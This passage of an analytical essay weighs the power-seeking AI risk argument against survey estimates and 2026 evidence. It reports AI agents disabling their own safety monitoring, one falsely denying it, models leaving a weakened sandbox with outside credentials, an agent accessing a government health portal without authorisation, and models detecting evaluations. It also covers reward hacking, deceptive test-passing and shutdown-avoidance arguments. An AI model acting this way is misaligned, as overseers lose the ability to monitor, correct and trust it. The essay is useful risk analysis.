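About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five organizations in the prediction, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the first question. That is well short of 80%, so Shah was right to doubt the claim, but it is still a majority, and the medians are several times higher than his own 4%.

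The comparison with Shah is loose, because neither question had a deadline and both covered more than power-seeking. The sample may also lean toward pessimism. Bensinger warned that people with strong views might have been more likely to reply, and that some would have known his opinion. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, described a similar survey, which they sent to 135 researchers in August 2020 and 75 answered. One of them later reported that the median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI was 10% with no deadline and 5% within fifty years. The 5% estimate, which runs to 2070, is the closest match in either survey to the question Carlsmith and Shah answered, though it also includes deliberate misuse of AI. The mean was 12%, because some respondents gave much higher numbers. Only about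 2% of those who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 19% in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger suggested that the results were also lower because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

On May 8, 2021, Shah also answered a question Bensinger had asked in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* about what further evidence people would expect to see if doom were likely. In that case, he expected that humans would seek power and resources much more single-mindedly, so there would be far more anti-aging research, hardly any holidays, and inheritances that nearly always came with conditions serving the parents' goals. People would be much worse at cooperating, so a nuclear war would have followed World War II, airplanes would crash more often, and unions would never have worked. The economy would reward generality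 over specialization, so universities wouldn't have majors.

He said he hadn't thought about it for long and wasn't denying contrary evidence, such as the botched response to COVID. The examples are also indirect, since the fact that people take holidays doesn't prove that an AI system would. But they show that, seven months before he published his 3% estimate, he was optimistic about how well institutions cope with danger as well as about technical fixes.

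## Would the remedies work? Alignment, deployment and warning shots

In 2021 Shah drew his evidence about how people cope with danger from airplanes, unions and nuclear weapons. By the end of 2026 there was more direct evidence, because companies had built, tested and sold AI agents that could work on their own for hours. This evidence bears on whether developers can align such systems, whether they will hold back the ones they can't align, and whether people will correct the failures that follow. These questions correspond roughly to premises 3, 4 and 5, and they matter more than in 2021 because premises 1 and 2 have become much easier to believe.

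### The first two premises by late 2026

Carlsmith's 5% estimate includes a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible and affordable by 2070. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length, mostly for software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. If the trend continued, the length would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little under two years.

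This doesn't settle premise 1. An APS system has to beat the best humans at something that brings power, whereas METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization. METR's time horizons also don't measure strategic awareness. But Carlsmith's 65% estimate now looks low, since more than forty years remain before his deadline. Premise 2 also requires less forecasting now, because companies already compete to sell AI agents.

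If the first two premises are certain, Carlsmith's 2021 total roughly doubles, to about 10%. Shah's 4% would become about 8% (0.04 ÷ 0.52), but only if his unpublished figures for those premises matched Carlsmith's. If his figures were 80% and 90%, for example, the 4% would rise only to 5.6%.

Neither result is an updated forecast, because the arrival date of APS systems could change the probabilities of the later premises. Kokotajlo argued that Carlsmith should give at least a 10% chance to APS systems by 2035, and that catastrophe would then be about 50% likely, since there would be little time for alignment research or warning shots. Together, those figures give at least a 5% risk of catastrophe, before counting the following 35 years. Kokotajlo's own estimate of a 60% chance of arrival by 2035 would raise that to 30%. Carlsmith rejected the 50% figure. He didn't think that early APS systems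 would necessarily lead to a quick jump to systems far better than humans at nearly everything.

### Can developers align these systems?

Carlsmith's first worry about alignment is reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in a proxy, the substitute goal it was trained on. One system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping it. Such flaws are usually easy to fix in weak systems. But Carlsmith notes that advanced AI is useful largely because it finds solutions people wouldn't think of, which also makes it hard to foresee how it will exploit a flawed proxy.

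His second worry, inner alignment, would remain even with a perfect measure of success, because modern training searches for a system that scores well but doesn't directly set that system's objectives. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and it will go to the wrong place when someone moves the arrow. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans have other goals and invented birth control.

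A system that recognizes a test can also defeat it. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test environment. When Ofria made the test harder to recognize, they evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, so some passed the test. The organisms did this without planning, and Carlsmith worries that a strategically aware system could do something similar on purpose.

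He still gave premise 3 only 40%. He thought it plausible that training very strongly against any observable power-seeking "goes a long way", if developers keep reasonable control over a system's capabilities and circumstances after deployment. Deception also requires a system to care about being deployed, gain enough from it, and fool people who are looking for exactly this behavior.

Soares compared "maybe it won't be very hard to align these things" to "maybe my code won't have bugs". For his concern to hold, alignment only had to be too hard to solve between the day the first team builds a sufficiently capable system and the day someone deploys one, not harder than every other technical problem. Carlsmith replied that evolution is weak evidence here, because nobody was watching for goals to diverge or designing training environments to prevent it. He also expected developers to have years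 of experience with systems capable enough for them to learn about the real problem.

Thorstad questions an earlier step. As a reviewer he had asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains why he thinks the existing ones fall short. He separates three claims:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
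- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and that its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

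A system can be misaligned without having any reason to overthrow anyone, for example if it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad argues that the known cases of bad proxies and badly generalized goals are far less severe than required, and that many involve very simple systems. He also told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

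The refusal is weak evidence, because a system can understand what people want without wanting it. In Carlsmith's example, sophisticated agents trained to get bananas might learn exactly what humans mean by good behavior, and behave well when that earns bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

Thorstad's reply to the mathematical arguments is stronger. He focuses on a counting theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of six states, one of which is being shut down. If you shuffle six different values among the states, shutdown gets the highest value in only one sixth of the arrangements, so "most" sets of values favor avoiding shutdown. But training doesn't pick values by shuffling. Thorstad's example is that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing more ways to harm her doesn't make it more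 likely that he could have turned out to prefer one of them. He adds that if counting did predict behavior, the danger would be easy to remove. Developers could give the agent a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it could never leave once it entered, and most agents would choose to go there.

This shows that instrumental convergence isn't enough to make catastrophe likely, not that catastrophe is unlikely. Carlsmith, whose estimate was 40%, never treated the matter as proved. His argument may also work with a weaker claim than Thorstad's third. Premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power, and under premise 5, many limited grabs for power can add up.

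Recent experiments support Carlsmith's hope that training against observable failures will help a lot. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods and data to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't help.

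Carlsmith suggested using reasonably safe systems to find better ways of aligning stronger ones, and these results make that more credible. But public benchmarks could already measure every failure in the experiment. If a system hid its objectives during the test, the agents would have no measured failure to work on.

In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Help Net Security reported that Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. Anthropic had placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic said this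 made its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as well when it is not being tested. But the 3.1% figure can't establish that, for the same reason that Ofria's test couldn't.

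### Would developers deploy unsafe systems anyway?

Difficult alignment doesn't have to lead to disaster, because developers have reasons not to deploy unsafe systems. Carlsmith points out that people wouldn't fly if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air. A company will struggle to sell cleaning robots that kill cats. Accidents are also expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. A developer whose system might kill everyone also has a strong personal reason to be careful.

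Carlsmith is therefore less worried about visibly bad systems than about ones that are useful and seem well behaved. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much smarter than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, but they would seize power if that got them more food. During a pandemic there would be enormous pressure to use them. People who refused to use them would lose business and elections to people who did, and the chimpanzees would gradually get more opportunities to take over.

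Competition could push AI developers the same way, because rivals can work on capabilities while they work on safety. And most of the harm from a failure would fall on other people, including future generations. Each deployment might carry only a small risk, but the risks add up over many systems and developers. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will be overconfident or reckless.

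None of this makes a race to the bottom inevitable. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but regulation, liability and customers keep their safety standards fairly high. One anonymous reviewer thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. But Nanda thought Carlsmith focused too much on rational costs and benefits and too little on biases.

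Soares expected those biases to be severe. He thought developers would feel cornered and convince themselves that a system was safe, so it wouldn't have to look very good for someone to deploy it. He compared the likely atmosphere to the novel *Catch-22*, in which the war effort is a farce. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible for subtle problems. But he expected that if the head of an AI company saw a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, the reaction would be much bigger than retraining it and carrying on. He also thought that bureaucracy and fear of new technology would slow adoption, even if no one was worried about alignment.

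He put premise 4 at 65%. He didn't go higher because failures adding up to a trillion dollars would be major mistakes, which nearly everyone involved would have reasons to prevent. But he was pessimistic about international coordination. Assuming that unsafe systems were both easier to build and tempting to use, he expected the least responsible developers to use them and others to follow.

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 include some of each. In April it withheld a model called Mythos Preview from the public. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called it both its "best-aligned model" and probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far, because a more capable system can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic (2026) then released a successor, Mythos 5, the model that left the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and rated its alignment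 risk "very low". For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but still released it.

A company can reasonably release a product whose risk it considers low, so that isn't reckless by itself, but it does show that a developer will go ahead without resolving its doubts. The rating also depends on people carrying out their own precautions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) went through mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. It had also let grading influence models' written reasoning, which can teach them to write what graders like and so make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In one instance, unrestricted and unmonitored agents had access to sensitive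 resources. The kind of control Shah favors can't work during such a lapse. Anthropic also kept a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 for internal use only, the kind of use that most concerned Shah.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The auditors should help with overconfidence, because they have less reason than the developer to believe that a system is ready. The commitments do less about competition, because they are voluntary and cover only six American companies. The minimum standards for internal controls also aren't due until a month after the auditors start.

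### Would people respond to warning shots?

Carlsmith expected warning shots. Weaker systems are worse at judging what they can get away with, so people should catch some of them lying, escaping containment or taking resources without permission. Serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and even international bans. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, possibly by more than was sensible, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

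He also saw reasons not to rely on this. Recognizing a problem doesn't solve it, and a developer who punishes a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems will make fewer obvious mistakes, so the problem could seem to have gone away. Some developers will continue regardless. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem.

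According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Soares doubted that large warning shots would happen, because he thought the range of capability in which a system could do trillions of dollars of damage without causing an existential catastrophe was too narrow to hit in practice. His analogy was that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could manage. If AI improves quickly, it could pass between those two levels of ability in a weekend.

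He also expected people to waste any warning they did get. He called COVID-19 a "10 trillion dollar warning shot" about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a few academics defended that research, whereas AI has enormous business interests behind it. Kokotajlo similarly expected people to patch the immediate problem while AI risk became a partisan argument. He added that reasoning like Carlsmith's would have put the chance of a nuclear winter in the twentieth century below 10%, which he thought was too low given the number of close calls.

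Carlsmith found the COVID comparison fairly compelling, but he thought some kinds of disaster would provoke a much stronger response. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people, and stopping it meant shutting down the internet, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. He replied to Kokotajlo that nuclear weapons, unlike most AI systems, are built to destroy things. He added that his optimism rested partly on the possibility that alignment is easy.

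Even if power-seeking AI caused a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith put the chance that it would go on to disempower humanity at only 40%. A system that outperforms the best individual humans may still lose to large organizations with AI of their own. It would need money, computing power and perhaps factories, and it would have to acquire them without people noticing in time to stop it.

The warnings so far have been small. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In one, an agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal. ABC News described two others in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied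 doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents fall far short of the trillion dollars in damage that premise 4 requires. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the portal breach minor. Even if each of the 19 cases had cost a hypothetical $100 million, the total would be $1.9 billion, or about 0.2% of the threshold. The Chernobyl disaster would also fall short, at about $770 billion by Carlsmith's figures. The damage would also have to come from misaligned power-seeking, and it isn't clear that any of these agents were seeking power.

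These cases support Carlsmith's expectation that people would catch weaker systems misbehaving, but they don't refute Soares, whose doubt was about trillion-dollar failures. The response has been faster than his COVID comparison would suggest, with OpenAI publishing the cases and Australia planning stricter rules within months, but it hasn't yet required anyone to give up much. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the breach happened in June and the government didn't hear of it until September. That delay would matter far more if the system responsible were still spreading.
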